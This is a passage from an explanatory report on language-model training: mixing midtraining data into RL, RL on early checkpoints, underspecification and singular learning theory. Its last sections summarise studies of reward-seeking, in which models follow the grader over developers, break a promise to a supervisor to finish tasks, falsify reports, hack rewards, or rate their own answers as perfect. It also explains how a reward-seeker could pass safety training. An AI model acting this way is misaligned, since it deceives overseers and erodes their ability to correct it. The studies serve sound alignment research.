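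$$F(\theta) = \sum_{s\ \text{static}} \lambda_s\, L(\theta;\, \rho_s, \mu_s) \;-\; \lambda_{\mathrm{RL}}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho_{\mathrm{RL}}}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

When the ten demonstrations and RL have equal weight on the toy prompt, the model still produces A, the demonstrators' mistake, 5% of the time, half as often as under SFT alone. A permanent mixture therefore preserves part of any error in the static data. Reducing the demonstrations' weight to zero late in training would remove A, but training would then also stop keeping the model close to the other demonstrations.

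### How the training loop works

The implementation extends the token weights used for pre-training and SFT to RL, where prompt tokens again have a weight of 0. A generator samples a group of responses, usually 16, for each prompt. Each token in a correct response gets a weight of $1/\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group that is correct. Tokens in incorrect responses get a weight of 0. If four of the 16 responses are correct, each token in those four has a weight of 4.

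The generator puts the weighted responses into a buffer that also holds the static data. The trainer draws batches from this buffer and updates the model. It regularly sends the new parameters back to the generator, and neither has to wait for the other.

A group's weights add up to 16 no matter how many responses are correct, except that a group with no correct responses contributes nothing. RL's share of the update therefore tends to grow as the model solves more prompts, without any schedule. This is close to the gradual change from demonstrations to RL recommended in the analysis of plateaus ("Running stages in sequence: forgetting, order and the division of compute").

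Running both parts at once made updates faster. In the mathematics experiment, an update without any static data took about 3.7 seconds, compared with 28.8 seconds for the conventional RL implementation. But the faster system used 24 GPUs instead of 16 and could train on the same responses more than once. In the batches that Song and colleagues inspected, the responses also came from copies of the model that were 12 to 44 updates old, so the model was fitting the successes of those older copies.

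### Logic puzzles: the whole pipeline in a small model

The first experiment trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text. The task was a logic puzzle in which several people live on different floors of a tower and the model has to work out who lives where. The midtraining corpus had 510 million tokens of program-generated worked solutions to puzzles with six to nine people.

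The solutions used clues such as "Ava's best friend" and "the person on the highest floor". RL introduced combinations of these, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". One setting used only puzzles with eight or nine people. A second added puzzles with 10 or 11 people to RL. The researchers also tested the resulting models on puzzles with 12 people.

The staged models finished pre-training, then made one, two or four passes over the solutions at one of two learning rates, and then did RL. The unified models trained on the solutions during the last fifth of pre-training, when the solutions made up between 3% and 33% of each batch. Each of their RL updates then included a few more solutions. All the models used MaxRL for the same number of RL updates, with two random seeds per configuration.

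The table shows how some of the models performed before RL. The puzzle scores are the percentage of single attempts that were correct on puzzles with eight or nine people. The last column is the average score on five general benchmarks.

| Model before RL | Familiar clues | New combinations | Loss on general text | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0 | 0 | 2.54 | 42.4 |
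| Unified, largest share of solutions | 52.0 | 1.3 | 2.54 | 42.0 |
| Staged, one pass, low learning rate | 65.2 | 2.1 | 4.14 | 38.5 |
| Staged, two passes, high learning rate | 87.0 | 1.9 | 12.36 | 35.1 |

The staged models were better at puzzles at this point. After RL, the best of them, in the last row, solved 24.5% of the puzzles with new combinations in a single attempt and 73.5% in at least one of 16. The best unified models had higher single-attempt accuracy on these puzzles, on the larger puzzles and on those with 12 people. Accuracy before RL was again a poor guide to accuracy after it. The staged model in the third row had the highest accuracy on new combinations before RL, but ended at only 12.2%.

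Repetition helped the unified models more than the staged ones. The best unified models were trained on the solutions for roughly two or four passes before RL. Among the staged models at the higher learning rate, going from two passes to four lowered final accuracy from 24.5% to 15.2%. This agrees with *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, where including general text in each batch allowed many more passes over specialised data before the model overfitted.

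The staged model with the best final accuracy had become worse at predicting ordinary text than a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a loss of about 10.8. None of the unified mixtures raised the loss on that text by more than 0.003.

However, midtraining in the staged baseline used only puzzles, whereas midtraining normally mixes specialised data with general text. A model trained on such a mix in a separate stage would probably have forgotten much less. The result is therefore strong evidence for keeping general text in the batch, but weaker evidence against having stages.

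### Comparing models at equal compute

The comparison above holds the number of RL updates fixed, but the models used different amounts of compute. Song and colleagues therefore estimated the total compute for each checkpoint. For a model with $N$ parameters, training on a token takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations, and an RL token takes about $8N$ because the model also has to generate it. They then looked for the best checkpoint within each compute budget.

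On the two puzzle sizes used in RL, staged training was most accurate at intermediate budgets, and unified training was most accurate at the smallest and largest budgets. On puzzles with 12 people, unified training was most accurate at almost every budget.

The paper describes coverage inconsistently. According to one sentence in the main text, staged training has the advantage, but unified training has the best coverage on the 12-person puzzles. According to the appendix, the same results show better coverage for unified training at small and large budgets on all three tests, while staged training is competitive at intermediate budgets on the two puzzle sizes used in RL. The appendix's description is more plausible because the summary figure also shows unified training reaching higher coverage within the same total budget.

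Two features of the comparison favour unified training. Each curve takes the best result so far from any configuration, and there were at least 25 unified configurations but only six staged ones. The unified model with the smallest budget had also been trained on only 133 million tokens of solutions before RL, while the staged model with the smallest budget had been trained on 510 million. The lead at the smallest budgets therefore partly reflects the choice of configurations.

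They also tested whether the single loss itself matters by comparing it with a version that averaged the RL and midtraining losses separately and added them with a fixed coefficient, as InstructGPT did with pre-training. With the same starting model and data, the single loss produced the highest scores on puzzles with 8, 9 or 12 people, but separate losses often did better on those with 10 or 11. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from mixing the data, although the single loss has no coefficient to tune.

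Continuing to train on pre-training text during RL, at about one token for every ten tokens of puzzle solutions, lowered the loss on general text by 0.03 to 0.08 in all eight comparisons, but reduced puzzle accuracy and coverage in most of them.

### Mathematics with a realistic midtraining corpus

The second experiment tested a smaller change on a model with 0.76 billion parameters. The model first went through ordinary pre-training on 355 billion tokens and midtraining on 18 billion. After that, the staged and unified recipes both used a 240-million-token corpus of web text, mathematics, code and worked reasoning, along with RL on about 12,000 competition mathematics problems. The staged model trained on the corpus before RL, while the unified models used it throughout RL.

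The table gives the results after 12,000 updates. The percentage in the first column is the intended share of tokens from the corpus. The mathematics and coding scores are each averaged over two benchmarks, and SciQ is a set of school science questions. The last column is the change in loss on held-out text from the same kind of corpus.

| Training | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, 32 attempts | Coding, one attempt | SciQ | Change in loss |
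|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2 | 57.7 | 16.5 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Staged | 24.2 | 68.6 | 20.6 | 53.0 | +0.047 |
| Unified, 0% | 24.8 | 68.9 | 20.3 | 50.2 | +0.074 |
| Unified, 0.5% | 24.3 | 68.3 | 16.5 | 62.0 | −0.087 |
| Unified, 2% | 24.0 | 69.6 | 15.4 | 67.0 | −0.127 |
| Unified, 5% | 23.9 | 69.7 | 15.9 | 65.1 | −0.147 |

Mixing hardly changed the mathematics scores, but it improved science knowledge and prediction of the corpus. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 37.1% with no mixing to 40.8% at the 5% share. Some of the gain on SciQ may come from format, since the test counts an answer as correct only if the model starts with the right label. Format is a less likely explanation for the MMLU gain, because MMLU compares the probabilities of the possible answers.

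RL on mathematics alone had raised coding accuracy by about four points, but mixing removed that gain. The corpus's own code was partly responsible. When Song and colleagues removed the three main code sources, a quarter of the corpus, coding accuracy at the 0.5% share rose from 16.5% to 18.7%. Continuing code documents may therefore have interfered with writing short programs on request.

Timing was another remedy. The next table compares four schedules with the same intended average share, 0.5%.

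| Share of corpus tokens | Mathematics, one attempt | Coding, one attempt | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5% | 24.3 | 16.5 | −0.087 |
| Rises from 0 to 1% | 24.0 | 16.3 | −0.087 |
| Falls from 1% to 0 at the end | 24.7 | 17.8 | −0.083 |
| Falls from 2% to 0 halfway | 24.8 | 18.9 | −0.063 |

Stopping early recovered more than half of the lost coding accuracy and kept the gain on SciQ, but the model lost some of its improvement on the corpus. The toy prompt showed the same trade-off. When the static data stops, the effects of training on it begin to fade, including the ones the developer does not want.

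The choice of RL objective also affected retention. REINFORCE left the model with a lower loss on the corpus than MaxRL in all six settings tested. At a constant 2%, for example, the loss changed by −0.157 with REINFORCE and −0.127 with MaxRL. One possible reason is that REINFORCE gives each correct response a weight of 1, whereas MaxRL gives it $1/\hat{p}$. The same amount of midtraining text in the batch would then make up a larger share of the update under REINFORCE.

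### Learning a new task afterwards

Song and colleagues next gave the staged model and four of the unified ones identical RL on 20,000 programming problems, with no midtraining data. The unified models started with lower coding accuracy than the staged model, but all finished with higher accuracy on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+. After 4,000 updates, the model trained at the 5% share solved 25.0% of HumanEval+ problems and 32.7% of MBPP+ problems in a single attempt, compared with 22.9% and 29.8% for the staged model. Within 16 attempts, it solved 58.5% of MBPP+ problems, compared with 52.1% for the staged model.

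At the smaller shares the advantage was often less than a point, a small difference on a benchmark like HumanEval+, which has only 164 problems. The comparison left out the model with a 0% share, so some of the advantage could come from the different RL implementation rather than the mixing. A similar test on questions about subjects such as physics and business showed the same pattern for accuracy, with unified models at 2% and 5% starting behind the staged model and finishing ahead. The 5% model remained slightly behind on coverage.

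### Why a KL penalty did not do the same job

A penalty for departing from the base model is a simpler way to prevent forgetting, and it needs no extra data. Song and colleagues trained the 0.76-billion-parameter model with three strengths of penalty and no midtraining text. Stronger penalties limited the rise in loss on the corpus, but the strongest, with $\beta = 0.1$, also greatly reduced mathematical accuracy and coverage. The models trained on the five mixtures, from 0.2% to 5%, all scored higher on MMLU than any of the penalised models.

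The penalty did have advantages in coding. The weaker penalties gave higher coding accuracy than mixing, and the strongest gave the best coverage.

A mixture unsurprisingly retains more, because the penalty is computed on responses to mathematics problems and affects other subjects only through shared parameters. The penalty also pulls the model back towards its earlier state, while midtraining text can improve it beyond that state. Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with a much larger model.

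However, the test does not settle the question for every kind of penalty, because the researchers added the same KL estimate that *DeepSeekMath* uses to the loss. The gradient of this estimate reduces the forward KL to the reference model rather than the reverse KL of RLHF, as the toy derivation for that method showed.

### What the experiments leave out

Frontier models are far larger than either of these, and only the puzzle experiment mixed sources during pre-training. Song and colleagues found no single mixture or schedule that was best for everything, and they offer no scaling law to predict the best one for a larger model. They also kept the learning-rate schedule unchanged when they added data to the batches, although the best one may depend on the mixture.

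Most runs trained on one RL task at a time. The Rufus-Air pipeline has seven RL stages with different kinds of feedback, and combining them in one batch would require deciding what to do when one task improves faster than another. Training on a new task after the model is finished would still be a separate stage, as it was in the coding experiment.

The experiments used automatic checks for all rewards and no human preferences, so they did not test the part of RLHF that fits this framework least well, a learned reward with a KL penalty. Ordinary SFT data played only a small part. One version of the mathematics experiment replaced the corpus's main code sources with tested answers to programming requests, but this did not raise coding accuracy. The evidence for a single training process therefore comes mainly from general text, midtraining text and problems with checkable answers.

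### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

If the boundaries between stages are optional, RL might be useful long before pre-training ends. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early RL works. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they started separate runs of GRPO, of SFT, and of SFT followed by GRPO, and continued each until it stopped improving.

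After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By the usual estimate of 20 tokens per parameter, efficient pre-training for a model of this size takes about 20 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL did better than SFT on single attempts and about as well as SFT followed by RL, although it used no worked solutions.

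The earliest results, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, were unreliable. RL failed to improve the model with some random seeds, and the figures are from the runs that worked. The pre-training data was also unusually suitable, since it was 20% mathematics and came from Dolmino, a collection that developers normally use for midtraining. A base model trained mostly on web pages might need many more tokens before RL has any successes to reinforce.

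The runs above used one solution per problem, but the dataset has about 23 for each, and using all of them changed the comparison with SFT. SFT alone then had the best coverage over 8 and 32 attempts, and SFT followed by RL had the best single-attempt accuracy. Varied demonstrations evidently contain methods that the model rarely finds by itself.

On MATH, the harder set of competition problems, RL without SFT was less effective than SFT. A larger model, with four billion parameters, pre-trained on the same data scored higher before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no greater. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased the gain from RL, which then matched SFT. Across checkpoints, a base model's coverage before RL was a good predictor of its results afterwards, as would be expected if RL works by reinforcing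 successes that the model can already produce.

Coverage also depended on the order of training. When RL followed SFT, single-attempt accuracy rose but coverage over 32 attempts fell slightly. When RL started directly from a base checkpoint, both rose. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT causes the loss of coverage that other researchers have blamed on RL.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. An early checkpoint solves few problems even in 32 attempts, so it has a lot of room to improve, whereas SFT had already raised coverage before the other RL runs began. Losses of coverage also tend to appear at larger numbers of attempts, such as the 256 measured in the theorem-proving experiment of Kruszewski and colleagues.

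Bansal and colleagues also combined the two objectives. At each step, one optimiser computes an update from a batch of RL responses and another from a batch of demonstrations, and the average of the two is applied to the model's parameters. Each optimiser scales its updates using its own record of past gradients, so neither objective can dominate merely because its gradients are larger. In the shared loss of Song and colleagues, the influence of each source depends instead on its tokens and their weights.

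Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this method had the best coverage over 32 attempts at every checkpoint. It also left general abilities intact, while every method with a separate SFT stage lowered them by 5 to 8 percentage points. Its single-attempt accuracy was lower than that of RL or SFT alone. The same tradeoff was weaker in the 0.76-billion-parameter model, which had slightly lower accuracy and slightly higher coverage in mathematics when the share of midtraining data was 2% or 5%.

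Comparisons between mixed and staged training depend heavily on the quality of the staged baseline. Bansal and colleagues cite Limozin and colleagues (2026), who warn that several studies of mixed methods used SFT baselines that were too weak, and that a correctly implemented sequence of SFT and RL can match or beat those methods. The overlong answers in the UFT experiment and the puzzle-only midtraining stage are reasons to take this warning seriously.

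Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training* keeps the stages separate but starts RL earlier. It adds a phase between pre-training and post-training that uses SFT and RL on text with interleaved reasoning. On five sets of mathematics and science questions, the full pipeline's average accuracy was 3.2 times that of RL applied directly to the base model. The baseline did not include the added SFT and RL, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of earlier RL from that of more training.

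### Rewarding next-token prediction

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies RL to ordinary text, rather than to problems with answers as in the approaches above. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes its reasoning, and then predicts the next token. It earns a reward if its prediction matches the text. Any document can therefore provide verifiable rewards without people writing questions or judging answers. Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason, so their experiment did not show that the method could replace pre-training from scratch.

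Although the data is the same as in pre-training, the objective is different. Let $c$ be the reasoning that the model writes after the text so far, $z_{<t}$. Its expected reward for the next token $z_t$ is

$$p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z_{<t})}\left[\pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}, c)\right]$$

Ordinary RL maximises this probability, while pre-training maximises the logarithm of the probability the model gives the token without any reasoning. The logarithm matters whenever the text could continue in more than one way. Suppose one word follows a phrase 60% of the time and another follows it 40% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts them in those proportions, but expected reward is highest when it always predicts the first word, which gives an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.52 for matching the proportions. A model trained only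 in this way would learn to guess well but would lose the variety of the text. Replacing ordinary RL with MaxRL would restore the logarithm and make the method maximum likelihood with the reasoning as a hidden variable.

The method also takes far more compute per token of text than ordinary pre-training, which learns from every token in a document in a single pass. If the model writes eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each, it generates 8,000 tokens to learn from one token of the text. Reasoning is most likely to be worth the compute for tokens that are hard to predict but not random, such as the result of a calculation.

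## What the training objective leaves undetermined about the trained model

Every loss in the common framework averages over prompts from a distribution $\rho$. A prompt that $\rho$ never produces adds nothing to the loss, so two models can have the same loss and respond to that prompt differently. Researchers call this underspecification because the data and the objective do not determine a single solution.

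Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the rules "collect the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. They lead to different behaviour only when the coin is somewhere else. Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning data with the same ambiguity, since the data fitted both following the trading charter and maximising profit.

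Two models can agree on every prompt and still differ internally, and the difference may become visible only when training continues. In the two-parameter example of staged training, the loss $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$ is zero at both $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the output is the sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, both models output 1. But an update that sets $\theta_1$ to zero leaves the first model's output at 1 and lowers the second's to 0.5.

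Randomness in training can also lead to different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times with GRPO, using the same prompts in the same order. The model's ratings of its own answers served as rewards. One of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, and another declared its own answers worth full marks. This illustrates underspecification only loosely, because the models' ratings could change along with their answers.

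### Alignment through the data

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current alignment methods, including instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO, work by changing the data distribution that a model effectively trains on. The data determine how the loss varies with the parameters, which steers the optimiser towards some region of parameter space. The parameters in that region determine the network's internal structure (its representations and algorithms), which determines what the model does on new prompts. Of these steps, developers directly control only the data.

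The weighted-likelihood form supports this description for updates with non-negative weights, but negative weights fit it less well.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also make a stronger claim than underspecification. They argue that training may favour a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss, even if the intended behaviour is the unique optimum for the training data. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that matches them on most training prompts may need far fewer effective parameters.

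### How a simpler solution can be more probable

The argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings can give the same outputs. It concerns a Bayesian posterior over parameters, not the posterior over responses in the Bayesian reading of RLHF ("Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as approximation of a target distribution").

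Let $\varphi(w)$ be the prior probability density of the parameters $w$, and $\ell_n(w)$ their average negative log-likelihood on $n$ samples. The posterior probability of a region $\mathcal{U}$ of parameter space is proportional to

$$Z_n(\mathcal{U}) = \int_{\mathcal{U}} e^{-n \ell_n(w)}\, \varphi(w)\, dw$$

This integral can be large because the lowest loss in the region is very low, or because many parameter settings in the region come close to that loss. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures the second effect. Around a minimum $u$, the volume of parameters whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ when $\varepsilon$ becomes small, so a simple solution, which has a broad basin, has a low $\lambda$. If the loss rises quadratically in each of $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. A direction in which the loss stays flat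 adds nothing to $\lambda$, and one in which it rises with the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4.

The exponential makes a parameter setting negligible once its loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. The settings that still count have a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, so $Z_n$ is roughly $e^{-n\ell_n(u)}\, n^{-\lambda(u)}$. With the smaller corrections included, the result is

$$-\log Z_n(\mathcal{U}) = n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u) \log n + O_p(\log\log n)$$

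Now let $\mathcal{U}$ surround a simple, misaligned solution $u$, and let another region $\mathcal{V}$ surround a complex, aligned solution $v$. Subtracting one expansion from the other gives the log posterior odds, if the smaller corrections cancel:

$$\log \frac{p_n(\mathcal{U})}{p_n(\mathcal{V})} \approx -n\,\big[\ell_n(u) - \ell_n(v)\big] + \big[\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)\big] \log n$$

The penalty for the simple solution's higher loss grows in proportion to the amount of data $n$, but the advantage of its simplicity grows only with $\log n$. The simple solution therefore has the higher posterior probability as long as $n/\log n$ is below the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in losses.

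Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its coefficient is lower by 10, as if the data determined 20 fewer parameters. The threshold for $n/\log n$ is then 1,000.

| Samples | Loss term | Simplicity term | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | 69.1 | 59.1 |
| 5,000 | −50 | 85.2 | 35.2 |
| 9,118 | −91.2 | 91.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −100 | 92.1 | −7.9 |
| 20,000 | −200 | 99.0 | −101.0 |

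The preference for the simple solution is strongest at 1,000 samples and disappears at about 9,100. By 10,000 samples, the odds are about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the complex solution.

The loss difference is an average over all prompts, so these numbers are less reassuring than they look for models that train on trillions of tokens. If the two solutions differ on only one prompt in 10,000, and the simple one's loss is higher by 1 on that prompt, the average difference is 0.0001. With the same coefficients, the simple solution then has the higher posterior probability until about 1.4 million samples. A rule of thumb is most likely to fail in rare situations, which affect the average loss the least.

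### From posteriors to gradient descent

Developers train models by gradient descent, not by sampling parameters from a posterior. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and need not end at the most probable parameters, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. They hypothesize that the parameters gradient descent tends to reach after $t$ steps resemble those that are probable under the posterior for some sample size that grows with $t$.

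Their main evidence is a study by Carroll and colleagues of transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then converged on one with a higher coefficient that had memorised the training tasks. This matches the predicted order. However, the simple solution was the one that generalised, so a bias towards simplicity is not always bad for the developer.

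*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found a similar order in reinforcement learning. An agent moved through a grid to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went directly to the cheese. At each stage its regret (the reward it missed compared with the best possible policy) fell and its estimated local learning coefficient rose. The first two policies were shortcuts, and further training removed them because they kept missing reward when the cheese was placed at random.

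The theory fits language model training less well in other respects. The prior affects only a term that does not grow with $n$, so the expansion gives little weight to the starting point, which matters a great deal in short fine-tuning runs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data, so the samples no longer come from one fixed distribution, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard as an open challenge. The argument shows that a unique, correct optimum doesn't guarantee the intended model, but nobody can yet use it to calculate how much data a real model needs.

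Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires understanding how data shapes a model's structure, and they answer two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for making models more capable. They reply that engineers built steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics to prevent accidents as temperatures and pressures rose. This analogy is weak evidence on timing, because the theory arrived after steam engines were already in wide use. The second objection is that networks are too complicated to understand. They point to interpretability methods that have found meaningful structure inside large models, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

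### Does a model follow its developers or its grader?

A model trained with reinforcement learning might do what its developers intend, or it might do whatever it predicts its grader (the process that scores its responses) will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second behaviour reward-seeking. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model give the same responses and earn the same reward.

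Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a set of software tests but refrains because it expects a grader to notice. This model seeks reward without hacking it. Conversely, a simple game-playing agent can hack its reward without any concept of a grader.

To distinguish reward-seeking from good intentions, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented the grader's preferences as facts. They did not state these preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. The documents described only what was rewarded or preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate behaviour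 it had read about.

Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that its grader likes a coding style may infer that users like it too. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a style $f$ and another authority $D$, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style $\neg f$. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Let $R_G$ be the share of programs written in style $f$ by the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$, and $R_D$ the share written in that style by the other copy. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

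$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R_G}{1 - R_G} - \log\frac{R_D}{1 - R_D}$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were matters of taste, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

The team tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. Changes in the measure during a training run are therefore easier to interpret than its value for a single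 model.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other authorities. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. The researchers also checked whether later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, but this did not adequately explain the change.

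Another experiment set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its coding assignment. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise. In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The last column applies the formula to the two rates.

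| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was fine-tuned on the documents. The fine-tuning made it much more honest, but only with the grader that rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern.

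Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that another group had trained to hack rewards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Not every reinforcement learning run seems to have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not find the increase. The study was a course project, and Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, but the result still counts against Meinke's view that models now generally converge on reward-seeking.

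### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying questions such as why reinforcement learning would make reward-seeking more common if well-intentioned responses earn the same reward. Researchers can use it to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and so test explanations they had mostly just debated.

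*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the problem with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be its average under the model. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by $w(y)/\bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$. The new average of the trait is $\mathbb{E}[w s]/\bar{w}$. Since $\mathbb{E}[ws] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) + \bar{w} S$, the change is

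$$\Delta S = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

This is the selection term. A trait that does not affect the reward still spreads if it tends to occur in responses that get higher rewards. Suppose that replies B and D on the toy prompt have a formal tone, so formality has an initial share of 0.35. When we condition on success, $w$ is the reward. The covariance between reward and formality is $0.30 - 0.45 \times 0.35 = 0.1425$. Dividing it by 0.45 gives an increase of 0.317, which raises the share of formal replies to 2/3. If A and C were the formal replies instead, their share would fall from 0.65 to 1/3.

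The paper demonstrates this with GRPO on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. A hidden quality determined the reward, and the researchers varied how strongly a trait correlated with that quality. Positively correlated traits became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer. The full Price equation also has a transmission term, which in biology covers offspring that differ from their parents. In a language model, a similar term must account for changes that selection among the sampled responses does not explain.

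If reward-seeking and well-intentioned responses always earn the same reward, the covariance is zero and selection favours neither. For selection to favour reward-seeking, it must earn more in some environments, occur together with something else that does, or spread more easily from one environment to another. Reward-seeking can earn more when graders are imperfect, because a model that attends to the grader gains wherever the grader departs from what the developers intended. The large increase in the model trained to hack rewards is consistent with this. Imperfect graders also cause over-optimisation of a learned reward ("The reward model as a second learning problem inside RLHF"), but this can happen without the model representing the grader.

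If a developer divides 1,000 updates equally among 10 environments, a strategy that works in only one of them gets 100 updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets one. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000 updates either way. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's framework likewise predicts that, with fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

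But variety also favours strategies other than reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic generalises well too and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The prediction depends on how well each strategy transfers, how quickly the model can learn the local alternative, and which checkpoint training starts from. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, like those that made B's gradient twice C's on the toy prompt even though both replies earned the same reward.

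### Can a target distribution express these effects?

On the training prompts, it can. The success-conditioned distribution on the toy prompt determines that two thirds of replies are formal. For a prompt $x'$ outside the training data, the framework specifies no target, and any change comes through shared parameters. If $S_{x'}$ is how often the trait occurs on that prompt, and a training step adds $\eta g$ to the parameters, then to a first approximation

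$$\Delta S_{x'} \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta S_{x'} \cdot g$$

Suppose the toy model also has a formality parameter, initially zero, which adds to the score of every formal reply on every prompt. The policy gradient for this parameter is 0.1425, the covariance between reward and formality. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the share of formal replies on an untrained prompt rises from 50% to 54%. In a model trained with the same reward and data but without this parameter, the share stays at 50%.

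A developer could add the new prompt to $\rho$ and specify a target there, which is what safety training does for known problems. But matching that target does not determine why the model responds as it does. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes reinforcement learning as strengthening both a rewarded behaviour and the motivation that led to it. With $m$ for the motivation, the response distribution is

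$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)$$

If two motivations lead to the same responses on every training prompt, shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change the model's distribution over responses to those prompts, so the cross-entropy, KL divergence and expected reward stay the same. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can therefore pass safety training and still keep its tendency to follow the grader.

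The contrastive measure of reward-seeking is even less directly tied to a target distribution, because it compares two copies of a model after more fine-tuning and so depends on how the parameters respond to new data. Two models with identical responses to every prompt could have different values of $\Delta_f$, just as the two models at $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ respond differently to the same update. Predicting such effects requires both the target for each stage and a theory of how updates in one context affect behavior in others.

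Current predictions of this kind are poor but better than chance. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports a forecasting contest based on SFT experiments. The researchers trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies, measured the effect on all 24, and invited others to predict the results. The best entries reached an average rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.36 with the measured effects, depending on how the scoring treated blank predictions, against a highest possible score of 0.85.
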